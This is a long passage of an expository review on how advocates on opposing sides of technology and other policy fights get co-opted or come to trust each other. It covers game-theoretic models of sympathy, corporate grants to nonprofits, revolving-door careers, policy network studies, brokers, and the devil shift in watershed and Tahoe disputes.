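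The advocate may not notice what has happened. At α = 0.3 in the lobbyists' game, he values a session in which she cheats him at 1.5 and a session of open conflict at 1, while his group gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. He could sincerely tell his members that the relationship was worth keeping, even though each session left them worse off than open conflict would have.

A smaller amount of sympathy helps even in this game. At α = 0.1 he would still retaliate, and he needs less patience to stay honest. If a breach would end cooperation for good, the discount factor he needs falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.9, he would keep his word over a bill worth up to twelve times the usual stakes, compared with nine times before. Her limit stays at nine unless she has come to care about him too.

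The reform advocate may have won over her industry counterpart. Ayres and Braithwaite say that hardly anyone studies officials who win over a firm's managers, and they think some executives accept demands they consider unreasonable because they dislike confrontation. In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, if both advocates gave the other's payoff a weight (α) between 0.2 and 0.4 and their own payoff the remaining weight, they could trust each other over a landmark law even if they never expected to meet again.

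How far an industry advocate will try to push her counterpart depends on the same numbers. In the game with a safe range, moving from open conflict to mutual honesty raises her payoff from 2 to 4. Pushing him past 0.4, so that she can cheat him freely, would add only 1 more. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the extra push to be harder, because it is easier to persuade people to treat an honest opponent fairly than to ignore a cheat. In the lobbyists' game she has no such reason to hold back, because he stops retaliating at 0.2 and her payoff goes straight from 1 to 5.

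Colleagues can change this by disapproving both of staff who exploit honest opponents and of staff who put up with dishonest ones. If each kind of disapproval feels to the reform advocate like a loss of 1, then in the lobbyists' game his temptation to cheat ends at 0.2 and his will to retaliate lasts until 0.4, which restores the safe range. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to have this kind of professional culture.

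All these figures assume that both sides' gains can be measured on one scale, which nobody can do in practice. The test for telling closeness from co-optation does not depend on the numbers. An advocate who has grown fond of his opponents has not been co-opted if he still responds to a clear breach.

### Sympathy and status

In the model, α rises because the industry spends money on lobbying. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that it can also rise without any such spending. The most mundane explanation, they write, is that officials want a working life without quarrels. They argue that most people settle when they could do better by fighting, because fighting is unpleasant. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, objects that they still underrate how subtle and varied interest groups' influence is.

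In a 2014 chapter on the financial crisis, the law professor James Kwak described a subtle kind of influence he calls cultural capture. He argues that officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, whose status they respect, or whom they know socially. These tendencies matter most when an issue is so complicated that the evidence doesn't settle it and officials have to decide whom to believe. Much of technology policy fits that description. A reform advocate with no engineers on his staff may have to take an industry advocate's word that a safety test is impossible to run.

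Cultural capture changes what people believe, which α does not describe well. Suppose again that a breach always produces a suspicious event, such as a hostile amendment on the night before a vote, and that one in ten honest sessions produces such an event by accident. If a reform advocate thinks that his counterpart cheats in one session out of five, he should conclude from the amendment that there is a 71 per cent chance she cheated. If years of friendly contact have lowered his estimate to one session in fifty, the chance is only 17 per cent, and he will overlook the amendment. He may be right to, since those years may have shown him that she is honest, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether he has learned this or been charmed. Kwak's argument about financial regulators faces a similar problem, because an official who had independently concluded that light regulation was best would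 have behaved like a captured one.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) provides better evidence on attitudes. It studied inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found three separate forms of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and some did not believe in being tough. An inspector could show one of these without the others, so a single α is too simple to describe real people.

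More surprisingly, these attitudes explained very little about how tough the inspectors' enforcement was. One possible reason is that most inspectors weren't sympathetic enough to the industry for it to stop them from acting. Another is that inspectors apply written standards, which leaves less room for feelings. A reform advocate has no such standards when he decides whether to accept an amendment, so his sympathies may matter more than an inspector's do. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting character trait, which is a reason for caution in judging a reform advocate by how warmly he speaks of the industry.

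Deference to higher status can silence people who feel no sympathy for the other side. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Joseph Rees's study of American workplaces where managers and workers sat together on safety committees. The committees agreed quickly on most problems and fixed many hazards that the official rules did not cover. In serious disagreements, however, managers sometimes just announced what the rules required, and the workers gave way. One workers' representative explained that a superintendent would have weakened his position by giving reasons. From this and similar studies, Ayres and Braithwaite judge that weakness, disorganisation and apathy cause more trouble in such arrangements than zealotry does.

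### Money

A grant can have the same effect as sympathy on a group that feels none. Suppose a company's foundation gives a reform group something worth *g* in each session in which the group honours its understanding with the company. Honouring it then brings the group *R* + *g* if the company is honest and *S* + *g* if the company cheats. The group stops wanting to cheat once *g* reaches *T* − *R*, and it stops retaliating once *g* reaches *P* − *S*. The same gaps determine whether sympathy has a safe range. In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, a grant worth 1.5 would make the group a reliable partner that still retaliates. In the lobbyists' game, the same grant would stop it from retaliating.

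The largest study of such grants is *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021). American federal agencies must invite and consider public comments on the rules they propose, and they publish a discussion of the comments with the final rule. Companies and nonprofits both send comments, and officials may give a company's argument more weight if an apparently independent charity agrees with it. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants that the foundations of large American companies had made to nonprofits.

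In a given year, the chance that a particular company and a particular nonprofit comment on the same rule is about 0.175 per cent. The chance was 76 per cent higher when the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. This figure compares each pair with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect drug companies giving money to health charities. After also controlling for how active each organisation was each year, the increase was 46 per cent. Grants made in the year after the comment showed no such link, which counts against the idea that the company and the nonprofit merely shared an interest in the subject.

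The evidence on what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. After a recent grant, the wording of the nonprofit's and the donor's comments was closer by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, a small difference that only just passes the loosest conventional test of statistical significance. Bertrand and colleagues worried that a nonprofit might use its donor's vocabulary to argue against it, so they also scored how negative each comment was. Grants made no difference to how well the scores matched. They took this as a sign that grantees were not secretly opposing their donors, but it also means that the grants did not bring the two closer in tone.

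When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16 per cent of a standard deviation. In these cases, officials at agencies that tend to name commenters also cited the company 33 per cent more often. Controlling for what each company spent on lobbying the agency did not change these results. Bertrand and colleagues say that the company gained at least the regulator's attention, but they did not measure whether the binding text of the rule changed.

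A nonprofit that receives a company's grant may have changed what it says in exchange for the money. Or the company may have found a nonprofit that already agreed with it and paid to have that nonprofit heard. In either case, officials who don't know about the grant will overestimate the independent support for the company's view. But only a nonprofit that changes its position has been co-opted.

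The cases Bertrand and colleagues collected include some of each kind. In 2010 Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works for affordable housing and credit for poorer families. The next year both the bank and the institute told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would shut borrowers out. Given its mission, the institute had good reasons to dislike large down payments, and Bertrand and colleagues say they are not alleging deception.

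Save the Children's case is harder to explain this way. It had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities. In 2009 it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, and in 2010 it dropped the campaigns. Whether this was a compromise depends on what the campaigns would probably have won if the charity had continued them, and money for other programmes is not a comparable policy gain.

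Telecommunications companies have used grants in the same way. When AT&T wanted to buy its rival T-Mobile, nonprofits that had received money from the AT&T Foundation wrote to the Federal Communications Commission in support, without disclosing the money. They included a homeless shelter in Louisiana and GLAAD, which campaigns against the defamation of gay people. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the press reported its endorsement and its AT&T funding. The episode harmed GLAAD much more than AT&T, as a group whose influence depends on its independence should expect.

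Companies also withdraw money as a punishment. The St Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, and a regular grant from Peabody Coal did not arrive. According to an NAACP report that Bertrand and colleagues quote, the company told the branch's president: "We only give money to our friends." In repeated-game terms, the grant gave the company something to take away when the group stopped cooperating.

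It is hard to say how often grants are political. An earlier paper by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give to candidates each year. Most of the nonprofits in *Hall of Mirrors* are not reform groups. Those that specialised in research or policy seemed somewhat less responsive to grants, though that finding was marginal at best. *Hall of Mirrors* gives more reason to be suspicious of undisclosed grants in general than to judge any particular campaign group, including the AI policy groups whose funding critics now question.

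### Careers

The revolving door is the movement of people between public agencies and the industries they regulate. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 1.9 million people in senior positions at 373,011 American firms. One in three publicly traded firms employed a former regulator. Firms tended to hire former regulators when regulation increased or when they were fined, and the firms more prone to cheating received fewer fines afterwards.

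These firms may receive fewer fines because a former regulator knows how to comply with the rules or avoid detection, rather than because former colleagues went easy on them. Employers also pay for the contacts themselves. Critics of the revolving door long relied on anecdotes, as Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door* points out, but studies like this one at least establish how common the practice is.

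The more worrying influence is the hope of a future industry job, which acts on people before they move. Among the nursing-home inspectors whom Makkai and Braithwaite studied, those who had held senior management jobs in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes to enforcement. But past employment did not predict whether an inspector identified with the industry or sympathised with its problems, whereas hoping for a future industry job did. If the same is true of campaigners, a reform group has more reason to worry about staff who hope to work for a company than about staff who used to.

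The prospect of an industry job can influence people even if no one makes them an offer. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) contrasts this prospect with a bribe. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower or an investigator can find. An official who has watched firms hire accommodating colleagues can infer, without being told, that accommodating firms may lead to a job. A reform advocate can likewise see which predecessors now have well-paid jobs on company policy teams and how they behaved in negotiations. He and the industry advocate may never discuss it, in which case a rule against secret deals would not cover him.

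A group can also soften without any of its members changing their minds. Makkai and Braithwaite found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave their agency, so those who stayed were gentler on average. Something similar could happen in a campaign group that spends most of its time in negotiations, if staff who hate the meetings resign and those who enjoy them are promoted. The group's position might then drift towards the industry's even without grants, job offers or friendships. Nobody seems to have studied this among campaigners, and the research on careers follows officials, whose powers and pay differ from campaigners'.

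A ban on changing sides would also have drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz warn that closing the revolving door can create other inefficiencies, and Makkai and Braithwaite call such restrictions a flawed policy. Reform groups need people who know how the industry works, and many of those people have worked in it.

### Closeness that serves the public

Reiss (2012) argues in *The Benefits of Capture* that the word "capture" ends the discussion too early, because people who use it have already decided that a close relationship is harmful. She opens with Makkai and Braithwaite's remark that not all capture is bad. They think regulators are wrong to believe that whatever is good for General Motors is good for America, and also wrong to believe that harm to General Motors doesn't matter. In the model, officials with α = 1 hold the first belief and officials with α = 0 hold the second.

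Reiss's main example is aviation. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of penalties. It made agreements for such programmes with 73 carriers between 1990 and 2009. Government auditors said that nobody could get this information any other way. Russell Mills put the total number of reports at about 900,000, and another of his analyses connected them with the safety directives that the agency issued. Reiss says she cannot credit the reports with the steep fall in fatal accidents since the 1960s, which had many causes, but she thinks the agency's close relationship with the airlines certainly did no harm.

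Her example of harmful closeness comes from the same agency. In 2007 investigators found that many Southwest Airlines planes violated a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned about the cracks as early as 2003, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers, and nothing happened. FAA staff let Southwest fly the planes and told the airline when to expect inspections.

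Reiss leaves it to future research to establish when closeness helps, though the model of capture suggests one difference between her two cases. Under the reporting programmes, the FAA gave up penalties for problems that airlines disclosed, with narrow exceptions for criminal conduct and for problems disclosed only because an inspection was coming. It could still penalise airlines that hid faults. At Southwest, officials stopped acting even on breaches they knew about. The reporting programmes probably involved as much friendly contact as the Southwest case, but the agency remained willing to punish.

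The comparison has limits because a reform group has no fines to waive. It can instead promise silence or public support on similar terms. It might agree not to attack a company over problems the company discloses, while staying free to attack over problems the company hides.

In *Virtuous Capture*, Wansley (2015) suggests that reformers who cannot beat a powerful industry should help build up other businesses that would profit from regulation, a strategy that has little to do with friendship. His leading example is a carbon tax, which fossil fuel companies would block if Congress tried to pass it directly. Subsidies for clean energy are easier to win, and as clean energy firms grow, they will lobby for the tax because they stand to make money from it.

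Wansley gives three reasons why the fossil fuel industry might not block the subsidies too, even if it foresees the threat. Its managers and lobbyists may care too little about distant threats. An industry that dominates Washington may be weaker in some states, where its rivals can build a base. And it takes less influence to win a subsidy than to impose a tax, so an industry able to stop a tax on itself may still fail to stop a subsidy for its competitors. He argues that similar shifts in the power of interest groups led to rules on air bags and toxic waste that industry had previously blocked.

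A reform advocate who grows close to a firm that profits from reform runs a smaller risk of co-optation, because the same rules serve both the firm's profits and his cause. The risk grows when those interests diverge. A company that sells safety audits would gain from a law requiring audits, but it would gain most from a law requiring the kind it sells. It may also decline to support stronger rules that would bring it no more business.

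*Regulatory Capture and Quality* (2017) presents a mathematical model of a political leader who appoints an official to deal with an interest group that can help improve a policy. In the model, the leader does better with an official whom the group can win over by improving the policy than with one who shares the leader's views and cannot be influenced. The official should also start out more hostile to the group than the leader is. The group then gets concessions only in return for something useful, and the initial hostility makes up for some of the official's drift towards the group. This suggests that a reform group can more safely work closely with industry if its negotiator is tougher than its own members but can still recognise a good amendment when an industry advocate offers one.

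## Which contacts carry information and trust across a divided policy network?

When two advocates become friends across a political divide, their other contacts affect how much they can trust and learn from each other. If they share acquaintances, news of a broken promise can reach people whose cooperation the promise-breaker still needs. If they share none, each can tell the other things the other's allies would not know, but few people will hear if either breaks a promise. Political scientists study these connections by mapping policy networks, meaning the people and organisations active on an issue and the ties among them.

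### How to map a network

Researchers first decide which organisations to include in a network. *Information Exchange in Policy Networks* (Leifeld and Schneider, 2012) examines the regulation of toxic chemicals in Germany in the 1980s. Schneider had listed 90 organisations from handbooks, parliament's list of lobbyists, press archives and meeting records. After reading their documents and interviewing experts, he sent a questionnaire to 39 of them, and respondents named eight more. Forty of the 47 replied, and the study kept the 30 that at least one other organisation considered influential.

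The questionnaire asked each organisation to list those with which it regularly exchanged information about chemicals control. It also asked who sent scientific information to whom, and the researchers counted a tie of this second kind only if both sender and receiver reported it. The answers fill a grid with a row and a column for every organisation. A cell contains a 1 if the row organisation has a tie to the column organisation.

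Reading the grid by eye can mislead. A ministry that everybody calls will belong to many triangles of mutual contact simply because it has so many contacts. Ordinary regression is little help, since it treats every possible tie as a separate observation although ties depend on one another. Many researchers therefore use exponential random graph models, which give the probability of a whole pattern of ties *y*:

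$$\Pr(Y=y) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\exp\Big\{\sum_A \eta_A\, g_A(y)\Big\}$$

Each *g* counts one feature of the pattern, such as ties that run in both directions, and η is that feature's coefficient. If adding a tie raises the count by one, the odds of that tie are multiplied by *e* to the power η, allowing for the other features. The term κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the German study the coefficient for shared committees was 0.31, so each extra committee that two organisations shared raised their odds of exchanging political information by 36 per cent.

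### A breach among six advocates

Suppose three industry advocates, Ian, Iris and Ingrid, often talk to one another, as do three reform advocates, Ruth, Rosa and Ray. The only tie across the divide is between Iris and Ruth. They have no contacts in common, so their tie is a bridge.

If Iris breaks a promise to Ruth, Ruth can tell Rosa and Ray. But neither of them deals with Iris, so they have no cooperation to withdraw. Ian and Ingrid will hear only what Iris chooses to tell them, so Iris loses only her relationship with Ruth.

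Suppose that Iris also deals with Rosa and Ray. Any two reformers form a closed triangle with her, in which all three know one another. If she cheats Ruth, the other two will hear of it and can stop cooperating too. By the earlier formula for third-party punishment, at δ = 0.6, this raises the highest stakes at which Iris will stay honest on a bill from 1.5 to 4.5 times the usual level.

The triangles give Iris much more reason not to cheat than they give Ruth. If Ruth cheats Iris, Ian and Ingrid will hear of it, but they have no dealings with Ruth to break off. Iris could break with Rosa and Ray in revenge, but she would lose two useful contacts who had done nothing to her.

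The same number of ties could be spread out, so that Iris deals with Ruth, Ian with Rosa, and Ingrid with Ray. All three ties are now bridges. If Iris breaks an agreement with Ruth, the news travels further, because Ruth can tell Rosa, who can tell Ian. But only Ruth can respond by withdrawing cooperation from Iris. Ian might reproach Iris, his colleague, or he might be pleased with the amendment she got.

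| Ties across the divide | Who can hear from the reformers that Iris cheated | Who can stop cooperating with Iris | Ties left if Iris changes jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris with Ruth | Rosa and Ray | Ruth | None |
| Iris with Ruth, Rosa and Ray | Rosa and Ray | Ruth, Rosa and Ray | None |
| Iris with Ruth, Ian with Rosa, Ingrid with Ray | Everyone | Ruth | Two |

Spreading the ties also helps with information. When all three run through Iris, all Ian knows about the reformers is what she tells him, and she may slant it. When he has his own contact, he can ask Rosa whether Iris has described Ruth's position accurately. Angst and Brandenberger, in *Information Exchange in Governance Networks*, note that exchanging information works better with more diverse sources.

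### Choosing partners when others might cheat

Real advocates choose many of their contacts. Berardo and Scholz (2010), in *Self-Organizing Policy Networks*, argue that their choices depend on how much they stand to lose if others cheat. In their model, each member of a group either cooperates or defects. A cooperator gains 1 for every other cooperator and loses *b* for every defector. A defector gains *b* for every cooperator and nothing from other defectors. If a share *p* of the others cooperates, cooperating pays more when

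$$p - b(1-p) > bp, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > b$$

At *b* = 0.3, cooperating is worthwhile if more than 30 per cent of the others cooperate, and at *b* = 0.9, only if more than 90 per cent do. When *b* is above 1, defecting always gives the higher payoff, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

When *b* is low, people mainly need to know what everyone else is planning, so their best contact is someone many others already consult. When *b* is high, they need partners who would suffer for cheating, so they do better with people who rely on them in return and with groups whose members all know one another. Berardo and Scholz call this the risk hypothesis.

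They tested it on water policy in ten American estuaries, the areas where rivers meet the sea, using surveys from 1999 and 2001. Each respondent named up to three people they had relied on most heavily in the past year. The first survey covered 194 organisations, and 125 of them were still in the second. Over the two years these networks kept 89 links, lost 108 and gained 146. The statistical model treats the changes as the result of many small decisions, each made by one organisation reconsidering one link.

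An organisation had about a 10 per cent chance of choosing or keeping a partner with no particular advantage. The chance rose to 18 per cent if the partner already relied on the organisation, and to 37 per cent if eight others did. Closed triangles had a positive effect, but too small to distinguish from chance. Organisations did not clearly prefer partners who shared their views on development.

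Berardo and Scholz infer that people in a new policy area mostly look for information and possible projects, with little fear of being cheated. They expect closed triangles to matter more once the easy problems are solved. This is plausible, but they did not measure *b* in any estuary, so we cannot tell from the study whether people would have chosen differently if the risk had been higher.

Other research gives the hypothesis some support. Scholz, Berardo and Kile's *Do Networks Solve Collective Action Problems?* found that, in 22 estuaries, contacts reaching across the network made an organisation more likely to join collaborative work, but a dense circle of mutual contacts did not. *Policy Coordination in an Ecology of Water Management Games* found that in the busier water politics of San Francisco Bay, closed patterns departed most from its model's predictions. A fight over a technology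 bill is probably closer to the high-*b* case than to the estuaries, because a late amendment can be worth a great deal to the side that gets it.

Washington lobbyists have plenty to gain from misleading one another. Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer (2004), in *Friends, brokers, and transitivity*, analysed more than 40,000 pairs drawn from the lobbyists, government agencies and congressional staff working on health and energy policy in the 1970s. Lobbyists disproportionately informed people with similar preferences. But among pairs with the same level of agreement, two lobbyists were more likely to communicate if a third party connected them. An earlier paper by the same scholars, which Berardo and Scholz cite, found that lobbyists look for contacts who do not duplicate their existing ones. The two findings are compatible if lobbyists want new sources but prefer to reach them through someone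 they know.

An introduction of this kind gives a tie across the divide some protection from the start, because the person who made the introduction will probably hear if things go wrong and also has a reputation at stake.

### Like minds or the same committee?

Lobbyists may talk mostly to allies because they agree with them or because they keep meeting them. Leifeld and Schneider tried to separate these explanations by scoring each organisation's position on six disputed points of chemicals policy, such as how far the industry should regulate itself, and measuring how close each pair's positions were.

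On its own, agreement made two organisations more likely to exchange political information. Once the model also included committees, influence and the other ties, the coefficient for agreement fell from 0.18 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agreement had no effect on the exchange of technical information in either version. Sharing a committee or having contacts in common raised the odds of both kinds of exchange. The odds that one organisation passed political information to another more than doubled if the other did the same in return, and also if the sender regarded the other as influential.

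The two scholars attribute this to the time it takes to find a new contact and judge whether to believe them. A committee supplies the contact without a search, so a reform advocate can meet opponents with little effort by sitting on the same committees. But the data don't cover how organisations came to be on the committees. If ministries invited those they already knew, some of the contact came before the committee.

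Being in the network did not guarantee that reformers would get much of what they wanted, either. Germany's 1980 chemicals law covered new substances but not those already on the market, as the chemical industry wanted. In earlier work on the same case, Schneider and Leifeld found that organisations at the centre of the information network held positions closer to the final policy. Their contacts may have brought them influence, or other organisations may have wanted to talk to the likely winners.

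In studies of California, shared beliefs play a much larger part in who contacts whom. Henry, Lubell and McCoy's *Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (2011) surveyed people involved in land-use and transport planning in four regions of the state. It found coalitions of like-minded people, held together by brokers who were trying to connect their contacts to each other. Henry's *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks* (2011) studied 506 people in five regions and found that they avoided contacts whose ideology differed from their own. They sought out powerful people, but perhaps only within their own coalition. Gerber, Henry and Lubell found that local governments with politically similar voters were also more likely to work together on planning.

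One reason for the difference may be that the German model counted committees directly. A model that leaves them out can attribute ties to agreement when they come from serving on the same committee. The setting probably matters too, since Berardo and Scholz suggest that the estuary networks were too new for people to have split into the opposing camps found in older disputes. Leifeld (2014), in a short essay also called *Information Exchange in Policy Networks*, concludes from the German case that ease of contact and opportunity matter more than agreement in at least some cases, and that the result depends on the kind of tie and the institutions around it. An advocate who wants to know whether opponents will talk to her would therefore learn more from looking at who already meets whom on her own issue than from relying on a general rule.

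### What policy brokers want

Where opponents seldom talk, a policy broker may link them and look for an agreement. Brokers appear in the advocacy coalition framework, a theory that explains policy as the result of competition between coalitions whose members share basic beliefs and coordinate their efforts over years. The theory usually assumes that brokers want to keep conflict within bounds. In *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously*, Ingold and Varone doubt that this motive is enough. Brokering takes time, staff and expertise, and someone with no strong views on an issue needs another reason to do it, so they expect brokers to act in their own interest.

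Ingold and Varone studied Swiss climate policy. In 2000 a law committed the country to cutting carbon dioxide emissions, first by voluntary measures and then, if those failed, by a tax. When the voluntary measures fell short, a coalition of industry, transport groups and right-wing parties wanted a "climate penny" instead of the tax, a charge on motor fuels that a private foundation would manage. Green groups and left-wing parties wanted the tax and ranked the penny last among four options. In 50 interviews at 34 organisations, Ingold and Varone found two bodies that belonged to neither coalition and worked for a mixture of tax and penny, the Federal Office of Energy and the Christian Democratic People's Party. In 2005 the government chose a tax on heating and other combustible fuels and a penny on motor fuels.

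Both brokers had something to gain. The energy office had a secondary role to the environment office on climate, and its main programme had lost 40 per cent of its budget. The penny was a chance to work more closely with the private sector, its long-standing collaborator. The Christian Democrats were divided over the tax, and combining it with the penny spared them a split and gave them the deciding votes. Neither broker had to invent much, but both had access to government or parliament. The energy office proposed the combination to the government at an informal meeting, although few organisations had supported it in the public consultation. A Christian Democrat headed the parliamentary committee in charge of the bill.

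Ingold and Varone have better evidence that the party was a broker than that the office was. They measured how often each organisation lay on the shortest path between two others, a common sign of brokerage. In the second period the party scored 13.7 and the office 6.1, against an average of 6. The evidence for the office is mainly its reputation for influence and interviews, including some with its own staff.

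Self-interested brokers can still help the sides they mediate between. Parliament had to approve the rate of any tax, and opponents could have blocked a tax on motor fuels by refusing every rate. Each side tended to exaggerate the threat of such a veto, and fear of it made both more willing to settle. A partial tax was therefore probably better for the green coalition than what it would have got without a deal. But Ingold and Varone describe the penny as too weak to meet the emissions target, and neither broker's gains depended on whether it met the target. A reform group that relies on a broker therefore has reason to ask what the broker would gain from a bad deal.

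Berardo and Scholz add that someone at the centre of a network can exploit the position, and can do so more easily once contacts stop changing. In the six-person example, a committee aide who was the only link between Iris and Ruth could tell each that the other was close to giving way. One direct call between the two women would expose this, so the aide benefits if they never speak directly.

Some brokers come from outside government. In 2010 the ecologist Aram Calhoun of the University of Maine began talks among six people about vernal pools, the small seasonal wetlands where many amphibians breed. Maine had restricted building near the most valuable pools, but developers thought the rules excessive and conservationists thought them inadequate. By 2014 about 50 people had taken part, including developers, land trusts and federal regulators. Levesque, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Turning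 Contention into Collaboration*, report that trust grew between these interests and that university members had high average scores as brokers. They acknowledge that Levesque and Calhoun attended every meeting and influenced what they were studying. They also drew the network from attendance lists, which record who attended the same meetings but not who trusted whom.

### What happens when a tie breaks

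Most network studies cannot show whether contact changes people's views, which is the important question for anyone worried about co-optation. *New Specifications for Exponential Random Graph Models*, by Snijders, Pattison and colleagues, describes these models as tools for networks "observed at one moment in time". If two friendly advocates hold similar views, a single survey cannot show whether they became friends because they agreed or came to agree because they were friends.

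Analysing the estuary data one year at a time gave misleading results. When Berardo and Scholz did this, closed triangles were significantly more common than expected by chance in both 1999 and 2001, and organisations seemed to seek out others with similar levels of trust. Neither result held up when they followed the changes from one survey to the next. They think the triangles were left over from old relationships that were fading. Partners apparently came to have similar levels of trust by influencing each other after the tie had formed. Organisations became more trusting towards stakeholders in general if their partners were trusting, and warier if their partners were wary.

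Trust seems to spread through contact, at least among people managing estuaries. The evidence from two surveys leaves some doubt, because a new director might both make an organisation more trusting and change its partners. The organisations that dropped out before the second survey may also have differed from the rest.

Stronger evidence comes from ties that break for reasons unrelated to the people being studied. When a United States senator leaves office, former staff members who now work as lobbyists lose that contact but keep their knowledge of the law and of Congress. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, compared these lobbyists' fees before and after the senator left. Their revenue fell by 24 per cent on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or sat on more powerful committees.

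This helps separate expertise from contacts, which the research on former regulators could not do. Lobbyists keep their expertise when a senator retires, so the lost quarter is a fair estimate of what clients paid for the connection. The remaining three-quarters must reflect other things, including skill and the lobbyist's other contacts. The estimate measures only what clients were willing to pay, and they may have overrated what contact with a senator could achieve.

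It also concerns ties to people with power over the law, which are worth buying for their own sake. Industry and reform advocates cannot vote on a bill. When two of them know each other well, their tie is useful because each can learn what the other side would accept and whether to believe it. Clients don't pay a separate fee for that, and no comparable estimate of its value seems to exist.

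## What makes opponents come to trust each other in long negotiations?

Opponents who share a committee are more likely to talk, but they can exchange information for years without relying on each other's word. Much of the evidence on how trust grows comes from the political scientist Paul Sabatier and his colleagues, who studied disputes over lakes and rivers in the American West. They used the advocacy coalition framework, the theory of competing coalitions that includes the idea of the policy broker.

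### What each side can concede

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the framework in the late 1980s and set it out in a 1993 book, *Policy Change and Learning*. They sort beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values that people carry from one issue to the next, such as how much weight to give liberty against equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a single field. In data privacy, they include how serious the harm is, who causes it, and whether government or the market should deal with it. Secondary beliefs cover details such as a size threshold, a compliance deadline or the budget of an enforcement office.

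Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expect the allies and opponents in a mature dispute to stay much the same for a decade or more, because people seldom give those beliefs up. People accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in the rest. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same mixed evidence on the death penalty to supporters and opponents, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. An advocate who changed her mind on a core belief would also lose her allies.

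Details are easier to concede than values. An industry advocate can accept an earlier deadline without admitting that the law is needed. The framework therefore predicts that bargaining will change details before values, and that core policy will change mainly after a shock such as an election or a disaster. The Swiss climate compromise fits this prediction, since neither coalition had to agree that the other was right about taxes.

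The two sides may disagree about which issues are minor. A company may regard a consumer's right to sue as one enforcement method among several, while a campaigner who expects regulators to be weak may think a privacy law is worthless without it. Negotiators who overlook this difference can mistake a refusal on principle for a bargaining position.

Weible and Sabatier (2009), in *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, compared adversarial and collaborative policymaking at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, using surveys from 1984 and 2001. Rival coalitions were closer on some beliefs in the collaborative period. Participants relied no more on scientific evidence than before, so better use of science probably did not bring them together. Regular contact may have done so, but seventeen years had also passed and many of the participants were different. Nor can we tell from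 a survey showing convergence whether both sides learned something or one side gave in.

### Opponents as devils

The original evidence for the devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, also came from Lake Tahoe. In 1987 Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin compared how people in the Tahoe disputes judged their opponents with how others in the same policy community judged those opponents. People tended to judge their opponents' motives more harshly than others did, overrate their opponents' influence and underrate their own. The distortion was larger when the two sides' beliefs were further apart.

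Cairney and Wellstead connect the devil shift to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. People who dwell on their defeats overestimate the strength of the opponents who beat them, and the resulting anxiety may lead them to trust their allies more.

The devil shift leads advocates to overrate both their opponents' power and their malice, and the two errors distort bargaining in opposite directions. Suppose a reform group can either accept a deal worth 40 if the industry honours it and nothing if it does not, or run a campaign with a 30 per cent chance of winning a law worth 100. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the industry will keep its word, the deal is worth 36 and the campaign 30, so the group should settle. An advocate who overrates the industry's power might put the campaign's chances at 20 per cent and accept any deal worth more than about 22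 if honoured, although she should hold out for at least 33. An advocate who overrates the industry's malice might see only an even chance that it will keep its word, value the deal at 20 and turn it down.

The belief in malice also tends to be self-confirming. In the earlier example of the hostile amendment, an advocate who expected cheating in one session out of five put the chance that his counterpart was responsible at 71 per cent. If he expected cheating in every second session, he would put it at 91 per cent. He would then probably retaliate, and if she was innocent, she would now have a reason to think badly of him.

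Laboratory research supports part of this account. Two studies in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, one on abortion and one on party politics, found that partisans exaggerate how much they disagree with their adversaries, especially about the values that matter most to their own side. Thompson and Hastie report in *Social perception in negotiation* that most people begin a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Such errors can hide deals that would suit both sides. Neither set of studies tested whether people also exaggerate an opponent's power.

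### Trust in watershed partnerships

From the 1990s onwards, landowners, environmentalists, businesses and public agencies in many western river basins formed watershed partnerships, standing groups that try to agree on how to manage a river and the land that drains into it. Members had often fought one another before, and they met for years. *To Trust an Adversary* (Leach and Sabatier, 2005) uses these partnerships to study how trust forms between opponents. The research project drew on 76 partnerships in California and Washington State. The study relies on participants' own reports of how much they trusted one another, not on a record of who kept their promises.

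Two traditions offer explanations for trust between negotiating opponents. In rational-choice accounts, as in a repeated game, people trust a partner whose past conduct and present incentives make cheating unlikely. This suggests that partners who have reached many successful agreements should trust each other more. Social psychology suggests that people also care about how others treat them, so they may trust opponents who listen to them and follow fair procedures, even when the talks have produced little.

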